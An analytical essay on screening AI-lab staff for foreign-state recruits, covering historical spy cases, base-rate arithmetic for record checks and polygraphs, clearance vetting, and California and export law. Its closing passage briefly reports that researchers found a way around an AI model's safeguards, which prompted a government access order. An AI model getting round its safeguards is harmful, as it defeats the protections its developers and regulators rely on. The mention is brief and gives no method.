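Robert Hanssen was more careful with his money. He had been a police officer in Chicago before he joined the FBI in 1976, and he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union three years later. Over two decades he received more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds, but he lived much like other agents with large families. He put some of the cash into a savings account in his own name, which a credit report would not cover. In 1990 his brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that the family had unexplained cash at home. The bureau did not pursue it and did not arrest Hanssen until 2001. A proper review of his bank accounts might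 have exposed him, but private employers rarely have the power to carry one out.

Ana Montes spied for Cuba out of sympathy and took no salary for it, so a financial check would not have exposed her. Marta Velazquez, a fellow graduate student who was already a Cuban agent, recruited her after they met in 1984. The two women travelled to Cuba on false passports in March 1985 for training that included practice polygraph tests. Montes then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she became its leading analyst on Cuba. She passed a polygraph there in 1994. A colleague became suspicious of her in 1996, but a security officer interviewed her and let the matter drop. She was arrested in September 2001.

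Montes, Velazquez and Myers were all working for Cuba before they got the government jobs that made them valuable. Their cases are a reason not to rely too heavily on the finding that most insiders turn after joining. Cuba evidently preferred to recruit people early and wait, and another state could do the same at an AI lab.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an AI lab has 5,000 staff, and five of them work for a foreign state. The numbers are invented, because nobody knows how many recruits any lab has. Suppose also that a criminal and financial check flags 5 percent of the honest staff, since honest people also have debts and old convictions.

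If recruits are no more likely than anyone else to have such a record, the check flags 5 percent of everyone, or 250 people, with an average of 0.25 recruits among them. Each flagged person has a 0.1 percent chance of being a recruit, the same as before the check.

A more useful check might flag 30 percent of recruits, close to the share of Herbig's spies who had trouble with debt. On average it would flag 1.5 of the five recruits and about 250 honest people. The chance that a flagged person is a recruit would rise to 0.6 percent, or about one in 170.

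That still assumes the signs were there when the lab ran the check. If four of the five recruits turned only after they were hired, their records at hiring would have looked like everyone else's. The check would flag those four at the ordinary 5 percent rate and the fifth at the 30 percent rate. On average, it would flag 0.5 recruits (0.2 + 0.3), and the chance that a flagged person is a recruit would fall to 0.2 percent.

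The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such a check. It is the share of recruits the check flags divided by the share of honest people it flags. At a ratio of 1, a flag does not help tell recruits from honest people. A check that flags 30 percent of recruits and 5 percent of honest people has a ratio of 6. Before the check, the odds that a given employee was a recruit were 5 to 4,995, or 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 6, to 6 to 999, which is the same 0.6 percent. When most recruits turn later, the check flags only 10 percent of them overall, and the ratio drops to 2.

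Catching more recruits would not be enough to make the check reliable. Even if it flagged all five, it would also flag 250 honest people, so each flagged person would have only a 2 percent chance of being a recruit. For that chance to reach 50 percent with all five caught, the check could wrongly flag no more than five of the other 4,995 employees.

Passing the check also tells an employer little. With a ratio of 6, passing lowers the chance that an employee is a recruit from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,360, so a manager would be mistaken to trust people more because they had passed.

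The 5 percent figure may well be too low. If the check flagged 15 percent of honest staff for debts and old offences but caught the same number of recruits, the ratio would fall from 6 to 2. A lab could reduce false alarms by counting only large debts and serious crimes, but it would then miss more recruits with small debts or minor offences.

The US National Research Council found the same problem when it reviewed lie detectors in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its panel imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, the same proportion as in the example above. It assumed a test slightly more accurate than was typical in the studies it reviewed. If the test were set to catch most spies, 1,606 people would fail, including eight of the spies. If it were set to fail few honest people, only 41 people would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

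| Check | Staff | Recruits or spies among them | People flagged | Recruits or spies flagged | Chance that a flagged person is one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, no link with spying | 5,000 | 5 | 250 | 0.25 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Records, 30% of recruits flagged | 5,000 | 5 | 251 | 1.5 | 0.6% | 6 |
| Records, four of five recruits turn later | 5,000 | 5 | 250 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 2 |
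| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 10 | 1,606 | 8 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Polygraph set to spare honest people | 10,000 | 10 | 41 | 2 | 4.9% | 51 |

The panel thought the polygraph too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening staff. The record check's ratio of 6 is about as good as the polygraph's at its more sensitive setting, and it depends on a favourable guess about how many recruits have debts or convictions. Psychological tests are not an obvious alternative. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, another PERSEREC study, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) concluded that it was too early to use such tests on applicants on a large scale in the hope of preventing insider attacks.

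Financial evidence did help to catch Ames in the end, partly because investigators had narrowed the search to a small group. The CIA knew that somebody had betrayed its agents in the Soviet Union, and it listed just under 200 employees who could have done so. With one traitor among 200 people, a ratio of 6 gives a chance of nearly 3 percent, about five times the chance in the imaginary lab. The evidence against Ames was also much stronger than an ordinary debt. Investigators found that he had made large bank deposits soon after meetings with a Soviet diplomat, a pattern that very few honest employees would have matched. Herbig's list of the ways spies were detected also includes financial analysis of people already under suspicion.

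### The case for keeping the checks

AI labs have to worry about ordinary criminals as well as spies. If 50 of a lab's 5,000 staff were inclined to steal money, and the check flagged 30 percent of those 50, a flagged person would have a 6 percent chance of being a thief. That is ten times the chance that a person flagged by the same check would be a state's recruit, because there are more thieves to find. Past conduct may also be a better guide to theft than to spying. The psychologist Eric Shaw's model of insiders, which security staff have used and revised for some twenty years, lists previous violations among the traits that insiders bring to a job.

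Identity checks raise few false alarms, because hardly any honest applicant uses a stolen name. A mismatch between a face and a passport is therefore strong evidence of fraud, even where recruits are rare. Ordinary vetting can catch some state-recruited insiders, most clearly impostors such as the North Korean IT workers.

Some recruits also get in because nobody does basic checks. Randy Jeffries had lost a clerk's job at the FBI and spent several years in drug rehabilitation before a Washington transcription company hired him as a messenger. He had no clearance, but the company handled secret testimony to Congress and had lied to government inspectors about its security. Within about two months he took home a pile of classified pages and offered them to the Soviets. A call to the FBI about his last job, or a rule keeping uncleared staff away from secret papers, might have prevented this.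 CPNI (2021), as NPSA was then called, warned that poor screening could let in someone who wants a job for the access it brings.

Checks may also deter people. Someone with a fraud conviction might not apply to a lab known to check for convictions, and an intelligence service might drop a candidate whose false degree would be discovered. This effect is plausible but can't be measured, because nobody can count the people who never applied.

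It is easier to estimate how much the checks narrow a recruiter's choice. If a lab would reject 30 percent of the people willing to work for a foreign state because of their records, the state loses that share of the candidates it could plant there. The lab gets this benefit without knowing which applicants are spies, but it also has to turn away many more honest people over a debt or an old conviction. The checks hardly affect a recruiter who approaches existing staff, because those employees have already passed them.

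When those existing staff are in debt, offering them help is more useful than suspecting them. Paul Martin recommends that employers support people whose problems might push them towards harming the organisation, since most will never do so. In the imaginary lab, more than 99 percent of the employees flagged for debt are innocent. A loan or financial advice would do them no harm, and it might keep one of them from accepting a stranger's money.

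## What can government counterintelligence see that an employer cannot?

The US government may know that an engineer has met a foreign intelligence officer, received payments that a bank reported as suspicious, or been mentioned in an intercepted message. An employer normally learns these things only if the engineer admits them or an official passes them on. But American agencies investigate very few people, so they may have no information about a recruit they never had reason to notice.

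Lyons, the former CIA officer who testified to the Senate in April 2026, said American companies "operate blind" before a theft. He said a technology company "has no way to know" that a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military, because no law requires anyone to disclose it. Lyons, whose organisation advises companies on this problem, is largely right about secret payments, but some foreign ties are public. For example, he points out that Linwei Ding openly pitched Google's designs to investors in China.

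### Who holds which facts

The government should know about a second salary from abroad, but often doesn't. People who live in the United States generally have to declare foreign income on their tax returns, and they must report foreign accounts holding more than $10,000 in total to FinCEN, the Treasury's bureau for financial crime. Employers can't see either filing, and both depend on the filer's honesty. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in the Thousand Talents Program and hiding income and a bank account in China. Lyons puts his Chinese salary at $50,000 a month. A search of the government's tax files would not have found that income, because Lieber had left it off his returns.

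Bank reports give the government information that depends less on an employee's honesty. When an American bank suspects that a transaction involves a crime, it must file a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, and it is not allowed to tell the customer or the customer's employer. Banks and other firms file millions of these reports a year, mostly about fraud and money laundering, so a report on a recruit's payment could easily go unread. The payment could also bypass American banks. Ahmad Abouammo's first payment from his Saudi handler went to an account in Lebanon under his father's name.

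Contact with an intelligence officer is hard for an employer to recognise even when the employee reports it. Yanjun Xu told the GE Aviation engineer that he belonged to a provincial science association, so even an honest report would have described a meeting with a science official. Only an agency that had already identified Xu could have recognised him as a spy. Any employer could search for his name after prosecutors published the charges against him in 2018, but the next officer would use a different name.

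The government also records when people enter and leave the country, and the State Department keeps their visa applications. An employer that sponsors a visa sees its own paperwork and the result, but not any security review by officials. Border records can still miss a trip made on a false passport, like the one Ana Montes took to Cuba for training.

Intercepted messages could be the best evidence that a foreign state sent an applicant, but agencies generally need a court order to target someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. The order requires probable cause to believe that the person is an agent of a foreign power, so agencies can't read an applicant's messages just to find out whether that is true. They may still collect a recruit's messages to a handler abroad while monitoring the handler.

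Pressure on relatives may be invisible to everyone outside the family. Lyons says that Chinese nationals are often the first victims of their government's system, which can threaten their families or use exit bans to keep people in China. An American agency might learn of a threat from an informant or an intercept. But the employee may well know first, so an employer that its staff trust could find out before the government does.

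| Fact | Visible to the employer | Findable in open sources | Held by the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second salary or talent-programme contract abroad | Only if the employee discloses it | Sometimes, in award lists, university pages or company records | Sometimes, from tax filings, informants or intercepts |
| Contact with a known intelligence officer | Perhaps the meeting, but not the officer's real job | Rarely, and only after the officer's exposure | Yes, if an agency has identified the officer and learned of the contact |
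| Foreign bank account | No, unless the employee discloses it | Almost never | If the owner reports it or investigators find it |
| Foreign travel | Work trips and logins from abroad | Some trips, through conference programmes and social media | Yes, in border records |
| Visa file | Its own sponsorship papers | No | Yes |
| Suspicious-activity report | No | No | Yes, and only there, apart from the bank that filed it |
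| FBI investigative file | No, unless the FBI shares something | No, until a case becomes public | Yes, and only there |
| Communications intercepted for intelligence | No | No | Yes, and only there |
| Pressure on relatives | If the employee confides in someone | Rarely | Sometimes, from informants or intercepts |
| Copying of the lab's files | Yes, if the lab keeps and reads its logs | No | Only if the lab reports it or an investigation finds it |

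The last row shows the employer's advantage. Google's logs had recorded Ding's uploads for more than a year and a half before the company contacted the FBI, and no agency is known to have suspected him in that time. The FBI knew about Xiaoqing Zheng's talk in Nanjing, but without General Electric's search, it would not have known about the encrypted files on the company's computer.

### What a security clearance adds

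A security clearance lets someone see classified information, and the investigation for it uses some of the government's secret knowledge to vet that person. A company can normally sponsor an employee for a clearance only if the job involves classified work or the government has designated it sensitive. An AI lab can't get its researchers cleared just because its model weights are valuable.

Applicants for a security clearance must normally be American citizens, so Ding, a Chinese national, would ordinarily have been ineligible. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on security at AI companies, cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them may have become citizens, but a lab that required clearances for everyone with access to its weights would still lose a lot of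 its best people.

The process starts with a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86. Applicants must report relatives and close contacts abroad, foreign property and bank accounts, foreign businesses, travel, and dealings with foreign governments. They must also report any job offer from a foreign national in the past seven years. None of the nuclear or banking rules requires this much disclosure. A recruit can lie, but a deliberate lie on the form is a federal crime that prosecutors may find easier to prove than spying.

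Investigators then compare the answers with government files, including the FBI's. For the more sensitive clearances, they also interview the applicant, as well as colleagues, neighbours and others whom the applicant may not have chosen. These interviews are more likely than a nuclear plant's reference checks to find someone who has noticed a second job or a strange friendship, because the plant's references come from the applicant's own list.

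Officials use the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4, to decide whether to grant a clearance. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance policy for the whole government. Two of SEAD 4's thirteen guidelines cover crime and finances, the subjects employers usually check. A clearance differs most from ordinary vetting in Guideline B, which covers foreign influence.

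Under Guideline B, officials may refuse an applicant who has a large financial interest in a foreign business or a close contact abroad whom a foreign state could use to apply pressure. Officials can also count against the applicant any unauthorised contact with a suspected foreign agent, or signs that foreign representatives are trying to make the applicant easier to exploit. Another provision lets officials use counterintelligence information, classified or not, that suggests an unacceptable risk. A private employer cannot copy that provision because it has no such information.

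SEAD 4 also requires less evidence to refuse a clearance than a criminal trial requires to convict. Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so they don't have to prove that an applicant is a spy. In May 2022 a Defense Department administrative judge denied a clearance because the applicant had not resolved concerns about foreign influence (Coacher, 2022). The department had sent the applicant its reasons nineteen months earlier, a longer delay than a lab competing for a researcher could easily accept.

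Foreign ties do not automatically disqualify an applicant. Someone with a brother in Shanghai can argue that the brother's work gives China no reason to take an interest in him, or that their own loyalties in the United States are deep and long-standing. Under SEAD 4, officials may not discriminate by national origin but should consider which country a foreign contact lives in, so in practice applicants with family in China have more to explain than those with family in Canada.

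People with a clearance face continuous vetting. The government used to reinvestigate them about every five years if the clearance was top-secret and about every ten if it was secret. It now runs automated checks in between, which can draw on criminal records, credit data, foreign travel records and banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Cleared staff must also report many foreign contacts and trips themselves.

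Congress gave investigators another power in 1994, the year Aldrich Ames was arrested. People with access to classified information must now consent in advance to let investigators obtain their bank records in certain circumstances, such as when they show signs of unexplained wealth. With that consent, investigators could have checked much sooner whether Ames's money came from his wife's family, as he claimed.

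Continuous vetting could also have flagged Ding. Travel data would have shown his long stay in China from October 2022, though not that he was meeting investors for Rongshu. Many honest engineers make long visits to their parents, so the alert would have been useful only if someone had asked what he was doing there.

Just Security proposes that labs adapt SEAD 4 for the few employees who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards, and add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. A lab could copy the questions fairly easily, within the limits of employment law. But without access to government files, it would mostly be checking employees' answers against public records.

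Even the full government process can miss a recruited insider. SEAD 4 states that "there is no positive test for allegiance", only warning signs, and that the process depends on applicants providing relevant information about themselves. Someone whom a foreign service prepared well might show no warning signs, as happened with several Cuban recruits.

### What the agencies never collected

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Organizational Assessment* (2022) traces American counterintelligence to the years after the Second World War, when government agencies built it to protect their own secrets and operations. The committee examined the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which leads counterintelligence across the government, and found that officials still disagreed about whether its mission extended to private companies. The center could offer companies voluntary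 advice, but it could neither require them to run counterintelligence programmes nor directly fund those programmes.

William Evanina, who ran the center until 2021, said in *Statement of William R. Evanina* (2022) that around 2012 the FBI closed its council for talking to companies about security threats. He also told senators that by the time the FBI opens a case at a civilian agency outside the intelligence world, such as a health research institute, the data is usually gone. Evanina now advises companies on these risks, so he, like Lyons, benefits when they take the threat seriously.

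These accounts are four years old, and officials have since paid far more attention to AI companies. But Feith told the House intelligence committee in 2026 that the US government still had no systematic way to notice when a young company becomes important enough for foreign spies to target. The government tends to find out when the company wins a defence contract, suffers a break-in or discovers an insider. It noticed the largest AI labs long ago, but it may not have noticed a start-up with a valuable new training method.

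When an agency replies that it has nothing on an employee, it may therefore have looked closely and found no cause for concern, or it may never have looked. Even an agency with good sources inside a foreign service may know only a recruit's code name, or have heard only that the service has someone at an unnamed American lab.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agencies suspect six employees at the imaginary lab with 5,000 staff and five recruits, and that one of the six really is a recruit. Each name they gave the lab would have about a 17 percent chance of being right, compared with 0.6 percent for each person flagged by the favourable version of the criminal and financial check.

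But four recruits would remain among the 4,994 people whom the agencies do not suspect. Each of those people would have about a one in 1,250 chance of being a recruit, only slightly lower than the original one in 1,000. A government warning would be worth acting on, but the absence of one would give the lab little reason to relax its controls on an employee.

The public list of espionage cases leaves out thefts that nobody noticed or reported, as Evanina (2023) warned the House in his *Statement of William R. Evanina*. The government's classified list is longer but has a similar bias, because agencies most easily detect recruits who deal with foreign intelligence officers they already watch. A foreign service can keep its best recruit off both lists by keeping that person away from those officers.

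### Why officials may not share what they know

Sometimes the agencies know about a recruit but don't tell the employer. If an informant inside a foreign service supplied the name, a sudden dismissal could lead the service to the informant. The FBI may also want a suspect to stay in place while it watches for the handler or collects evidence for a trial. In the meantime, the suspect may still have access to the lab's files.

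Secret evidence is also hard to use in a public dispute. Lyons says that the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, as having military ties, and that Xiaomi won a court challenge because the Pentagon could not produce enough unclassified evidence. A lab that fired an engineer because of a secret warning could face a similar difficulty if the engineer sued. The warning might also be mistaken, and an engineer who never heard the evidence could not correct it.

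Evanina wanted the government to declassify more of what it collects and to warn companies faster. He compared agencies working on cyber-attacks and foreign spying to people who watch someone seal and mail a letter, and sometimes even know the address. The comparison may overstate what the agencies see, since it holds only if they were watching the right person.

### Nvidia and the government's assurance

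An employer may know about an executive's relationships, but it usually cannot tell whether one of those contacts works for a foreign intelligence service. Government counterintelligence may be able to, because it can check the contact against classified reporting and intercepted communications. Criminal and financial checks include neither source, so a board with this kind of concern may have to rely on the government's assessment.

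The board said that input from senior levels of the US government had made it confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* reports that the company's statement did not name the officials or describe their evidence. President Trump had spent the previous week calling for Huang's return, and the news site Semafor reported that he joined a board meeting by phone to argue for it.

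The assurance may have been sound. Huang later told senators that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). But outsiders can't tell how much the assurance reflected a review of intelligence files and how much the president's wishes. In a television interview, Trump qualified the assurance, saying the government had given it "at least with everything we know, and we know a lot" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting*).

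There are conflicting accounts of what the government knew. Raw Story's *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (2026) relays a New York Times account in which people familiar with US intelligence said Trump had received at least two warnings that the woman was reporting to Chinese intelligence. Trump has said that nobody flagged her as a possible spy. *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December that officials had never warned him either, and that he had never reported the relationship.

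If the Times's sources and Huang are all telling the truth, agencies suspected a woman close to the head of a leading AI company and nobody told him. Neither account has been tested in court, and Congress is still investigating.

### What open-source research can find

Some evidence of foreign ties is available to anyone who knows where to look and can read the language. Company registers list directors and shareholders, patents name inventors, and research papers give their authors' institutions. Universities and local governments sometimes announce the experts they have recruited. Employers can hire specialist firms to search these sources, though the law limits how they may use the results.

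Feith describes what research firms and journalists have found through such searches. The company Strider has identified more than 2,700 Chinese research papers on weaknesses in power grids. Press reports traced a trailer park beside Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, home of the B-2 bomber, through a web of companies to owners with alleged links to Chinese intelligence. Neither example involves employees, but the same methods can connect an engineer to a company abroad.

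Of the known insiders, Zheng is probably the one whom a search of Chinese company records was most likely to catch. It might have found the company he left out of his disclosure to General Electric and shown how close its products were to his work on turbines. GE took months to reply to him, which was enough time for such a search. A search on Ding would have found something only in the autumn of 2023, after he registered his company and MiraclePlus wrote about him.

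Patents are slower because China, like the United States, usually publishes an application eighteen months after the inventor files it. An employee's name on another company's Chinese patent would be good evidence of undisclosed work, but the employee could have joined and left the lab before the application was published.

Lists of talent-programme members have become harder to find. Chinese universities often publicised their Thousand Talents recruits until 2018, when American investigators were growing more interested and Chinese authorities told institutions to stop mentioning the programme. Many names then disappeared from the web. Some Chinese databases of companies and academic papers have also restricted foreign users since about 2023. Archived copies help with the older names, but a lab is more likely to need recent ones.

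A name search can also turn up the wrong person. Many people in China share the same name, and different Chinese names can look identical in the Latin alphabet. A researcher needs the original characters and preferably a birth date, a past employer or a photograph. Without these, a lab could accuse an honest engineer of owning a stranger's company.

Even a correct match may be weak evidence of wrongdoing. Just Security cites a count in which 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, so a great many honest employees have a degree or a past co-author from there. A current paid job hidden from the lab is much rarer and much better evidence that something is wrong.

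An employer can also learn from open sources who wants its technology. Prosecutors said in an indictment, which Evanina quoted in 2023, that China had publicly made memory chips a national priority before the theft from Micron. Stephen Chen, who ran a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan, left for United Microelectronics in 2015 and recruited several former colleagues. He also arranged a partnership with Fujian Jinhua, which the Chinese state had set up in February 2016 to make these chips. Micron could have followed much of this in the business press and taken more care with employees leaving to join Chen, but it could not have learned there that one of them was downloading more than 900 files.

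The same limit applies to the GE Aviation case. The invitation to speak came from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which has well-known ties to China's defence industry. If the engineer had told GE about the trip, the company could have found those ties in minutes, but no search would have revealed that Xu was a Chinese intelligence officer.

Open-source research therefore works best on people who need publicity, such as a founder looking for investors or a scientist collecting an award. A recruit who only answers a handler's questions has no reason to register a company or appear on a website. Abouammo's Saudi payments left no known public trace until the FBI's investigation became a criminal case.

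## What may an employer lawfully ask about foreign ties?

An AI lab in California may ask applicants whether a foreign government, university or company pays them, and it may reject anyone who lies. It may search foreign company records for their names. It generally may not refuse to hire people because they or their parents come from China. The rules are stricter when the lab pays an outside firm to investigate, or when the job involves technology whose export the US government restricts.

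Suppose such a lab wants to hire an engineer who grew up in Beijing, took a master's degree in the United States and now works in California on an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. The job would give her access to model weights.

### Questions at the interview

A lab can ask an applicant about outside jobs, contracts, shares in foreign companies and membership of talent programmes. It should ask the same questions of everyone who would have the same access. If it asks only applicants with Chinese names, a rejected applicant can use that as evidence of discrimination. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act also bars non-job-related questions that suggest a preference about ancestry or national origin. A question about paid technical work abroad is clearly relevant to protecting secrets, but one about where an applicant's parents grew up is not.

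The wording of the question matters for security too. Lyons told the Senate that researchers in talent programmes often don't know the sponsoring organisation works for the Chinese government. An engineer in that position could honestly answer no if asked whether she worked for a foreign state. The lab would learn more by asking about every outside organisation that pays her or expects work from her.

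### Criminal and credit records

Under California's Fair Chance Act, most employers can't ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer. If a lab then finds one, it must weigh how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and how relevant it is to the job. Before finally rejecting the applicant, the lab must provide a copy of any report it relied on and allow at least five business days to respond. A conviction for stealing trade secrets is clearly relevant to a job with access to model weights, so the lab could probably justify withdrawing the offer.

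The lab can't consider an arrest that never led to a conviction, but it may ask about a charge still awaiting trial, so it could ask the engineers in the Ghandali case about their indictment. California also bars background-check firms from reporting most convictions more than seven years after the case ended or the person left prison or parole, while federal law sets no time limit. A California report could therefore omit the conviction of a thief who left prison eight years ago.

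California bars employers from running credit checks for most jobs. Section 1024.5 of the state's Labor Code lists the exceptions, which include managers and people with access to trade secrets. Model weights and unpublished training methods should qualify as trade secrets if the lab takes reasonable care to protect them, so the lab can check this engineer's credit. It must tell her which exception it is using, according to the 2025 edition of *Cal-Peculiarities*, the law firm Seyfarth's guide to California employment law. But the lab could not copy the nuclear industry, which checks the credit of everyone with unescorted access, because a receptionist or cleaner with a building pass may have no access to trade secrets.

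### Hiring a firm to investigate

Most employers pay a screening company to search records. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 then applies, and it covers reports on character and reputation as well as debt. A lab must tell an engineer in writing that it may obtain a report, and she must agree in writing. The notice must be a separate document, although an employer may hand it over with other hiring papers, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*. Before the lab rejects her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights.

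California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act also requires the lab to tell the engineer, before the investigation starts, which firm will conduct it and what its nature and scope will be (*Civil Code section 1786.16*). She must consent in writing. If she ticks a box asking for a copy of the report, the lab must send it within three business days of receiving the report, even if it intends to hire her. For at least two years afterwards, she can also get a copy from the firm under *Civil Code section 1786.11*.

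The California act originally covered only reports based on personal interviews. In 1998 the legislature extended it to information "obtained through any means". Before then, the act would not have covered a firm that only looked up the engineer in Chinese company registers. It now does if the firm's report bears on her character, reputation or way of life. The Supreme Court of California recounted this history in *Connor v. First Student, Inc* (2018), in which bus drivers sued over background checks. Their employer argued that the act was too vague because it overlapped with the state's credit-reporting law, but the court disagreed and said employers could comply with both.

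An employer that breaks the act owes at least $10,000 plus legal costs in an individual lawsuit, and a court can add punitive damages if the violation was wilful or grossly negligent, according to the *2010 California Code*. Applicants can't sign away their rights under the act.

### Does California law prevent counterintelligence checks?

The California act allows an outside firm to investigate an applicant's foreign ties as long as the applicant knows, agrees and can read the result. Lyons argues that the act in effect prevents companies from carrying out counterintelligence assessments, because applicants should not see them, but the act's text does not support so broad a claim.

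That openness has a drawback. If a firm reports that the engineer is a director of a company in Shenzhen, she learns that the lab was able to find the company. A real recruit could warn her handler, who might hide the next recruit's company better. The damage would be greater if the report revealed an informant or secret intelligence, but a private firm seldom has either.

The act also partly protects people who talk to investigators. An applicant may inspect the firm's whole file, but section 1786.10 of the *California Code, Civil Code* lets the firm withhold many of its sources unless the applicant sues. A former colleague who described the engineer's second job could therefore stay anonymous at first. The firm would still have to reveal sources that were public records or commercial databases.

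Openness helps honest applicants because they can correct mistakes, such as a match with someone who has the same name. An engineer who saw that a report had confused her with a company director in Shenzhen could show that the director was ten years older and had never lived in Beijing. If the lab kept the report secret, it might reject her because of someone else's business and never discover the mistake.

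Lyons's claim is weakest for research the lab does itself. The act defines an agency as someone who, for money, collects information about people to furnish reports to third parties. A lab's own security team doesn't do that, and *Civil Code section 1786.55* exempts an employer's in-house background investigations from the act, except for the requirements in section 1786.53. Under that section, in FindLaw's edition of the code, a lab that finds certain public records on its own must give the applicant a copy within seven days unless she has waived that right. If it rejects her because of the records, it must give her a copy even if she signed a waiver. The section covers records of arrests, indictments, convictions, civil court actions, tax liens and unpaid judgments. It doesn't list company registrations, patents or university web pages.

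| Who does the research | Notice and consent beforehand | Copy for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Outside firm, no suspicion of wrongdoing | Required | If she asks, and before any rejection based on the report |
| Outside firm, wrongdoing suspected | Not required by California's act | Not automatic, but some duties follow a dismissal or rejection |
| Lab's own search of court records | Not required by either act | Within seven days unless waived, and always after a rejection based on them |
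| Lab's own search of company registers and patents | Not required by either act | Not required by either act |

A lab may also have to disclose some of its in-house research. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which has fully covered job applicants since 2023, requires large companies to tell people what kinds of personal information they collect and to disclose much of it on request. The act exempts publicly available information, so the lab might not have to disclose a page copied from a company register, but its own conclusion that the engineer is a risk might not be exempt. Lyons did not mention this law, which may be a bigger obstacle to a secret in-house assessment than the law he criticised.

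A large lab can employ people who read Chinese and know where to search. A start-up probably has to hire a firm, so California's act burdens start-ups more. It is less clear how the act applies to a lab that runs its own searches in a commercial database. The database company may say it sells a research tool, but it could look like a reporting agency if it assembles profiles of named people for employers.

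Congress could override California's act, as Lyons proposes, but a lab using an outside firm would still have to follow the federal act. The lab would need the applicant's consent and would have to show her the report before rejecting her because of it. Congress would also have to change the federal act to allow the secret assessments Lyons wants.

The California act makes more difference after hiring. Suppose the lab has a written ban on undisclosed outside jobs and wants an outside firm to check every employee once a year. The federal act has an exception for investigations into compliance with an employer's existing written policies, so the lab could probably do this without notice. California's exception applies only when the employer suspects the particular employee of wrongdoing. Routine checks on everyone therefore need notice and consent, and employees who know when a search is coming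 can remove evidence beforehand.

A lab has much more freedom to investigate an employee once it has a specific suspicion. After Google noticed Linwei Ding's uploads in December 2023, it could have hired investigators to search Chinese sources without telling him first.

### National origin and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. Its national-security exception lets an employer refuse an applicant who hasn't met a security requirement, such as a clearance, that a federal statute or executive order imposes on the job. The exception doesn't cover a lab that rejects Chinese engineers because it believes they are dangerous.

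A separate section of federal immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, bars most employers from preferring citizens over permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. This section does not protect the engineer on an H-1B visa from citizenship discrimination. But if the lab refused her while hiring French engineers on the same visa, she could argue that the real reason was her national origin. An older civil-rights law, 42 U.S.C. 1981, may also protect her as a non-citizen.

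The engineer's legal position would improve if she became a permanent resident, although her family, education and contacts in China would stay the same. The law does not treat her current immigration status or permanent residence as a measure of loyalty.

### When showing someone a file is an export

If a lab in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, the US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations treat this as an export to China, called a "deemed export". The rule applies to "foreign persons", which excludes American citizens and permanent residents, as the Harvard Law Review explains in *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The relevant country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the engineer had become a Canadian citizen before moving to California, the same act would count as an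 export to Canada.

Whether a lab needs an export licence for a Chinese engineer depends on the technology she will work on. Many designs for advanced chips are controlled, so a lab that makes its own hardware may need a licence before she can work on it. The rules for model weights are less certain. A Biden administration rule would have controlled the export of some weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. According to Just Security, a model's answers can also contain controlled information, for example when staff test whether it can help design a chemical weapon.

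Each licence application covers one person and includes their résumé, which officials examine for the risk that the technology will reach someone else. The employee must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Separate rules cover military technical data, and the government's policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests that labs keep such employees off the relevant weapons tests but let them use the models for other work.

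Export law gives the lab a legitimate reason to ask about nationality, but only to find out whether it needs a licence. The lab should keep this question separate from the check that each new employee is allowed to work in the United States. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department allegations that it had combined the two and made permanent residents show foreign passports, which export law did not require.

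Export rules do little to identify recruits. No deemed-export rule would have restricted Ahmad Abouammo, the American citizen at Twitter.

### Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied the deemed-export idea to a whole workforce when he ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter as covering foreign persons "wherever located". That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, as the company confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

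Anthropic said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's summary of the company's statement in *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Foreign staff lost access because the government was worried about what users could make the model do. No public account suggests that officials suspected an Anthropic employee of spying.

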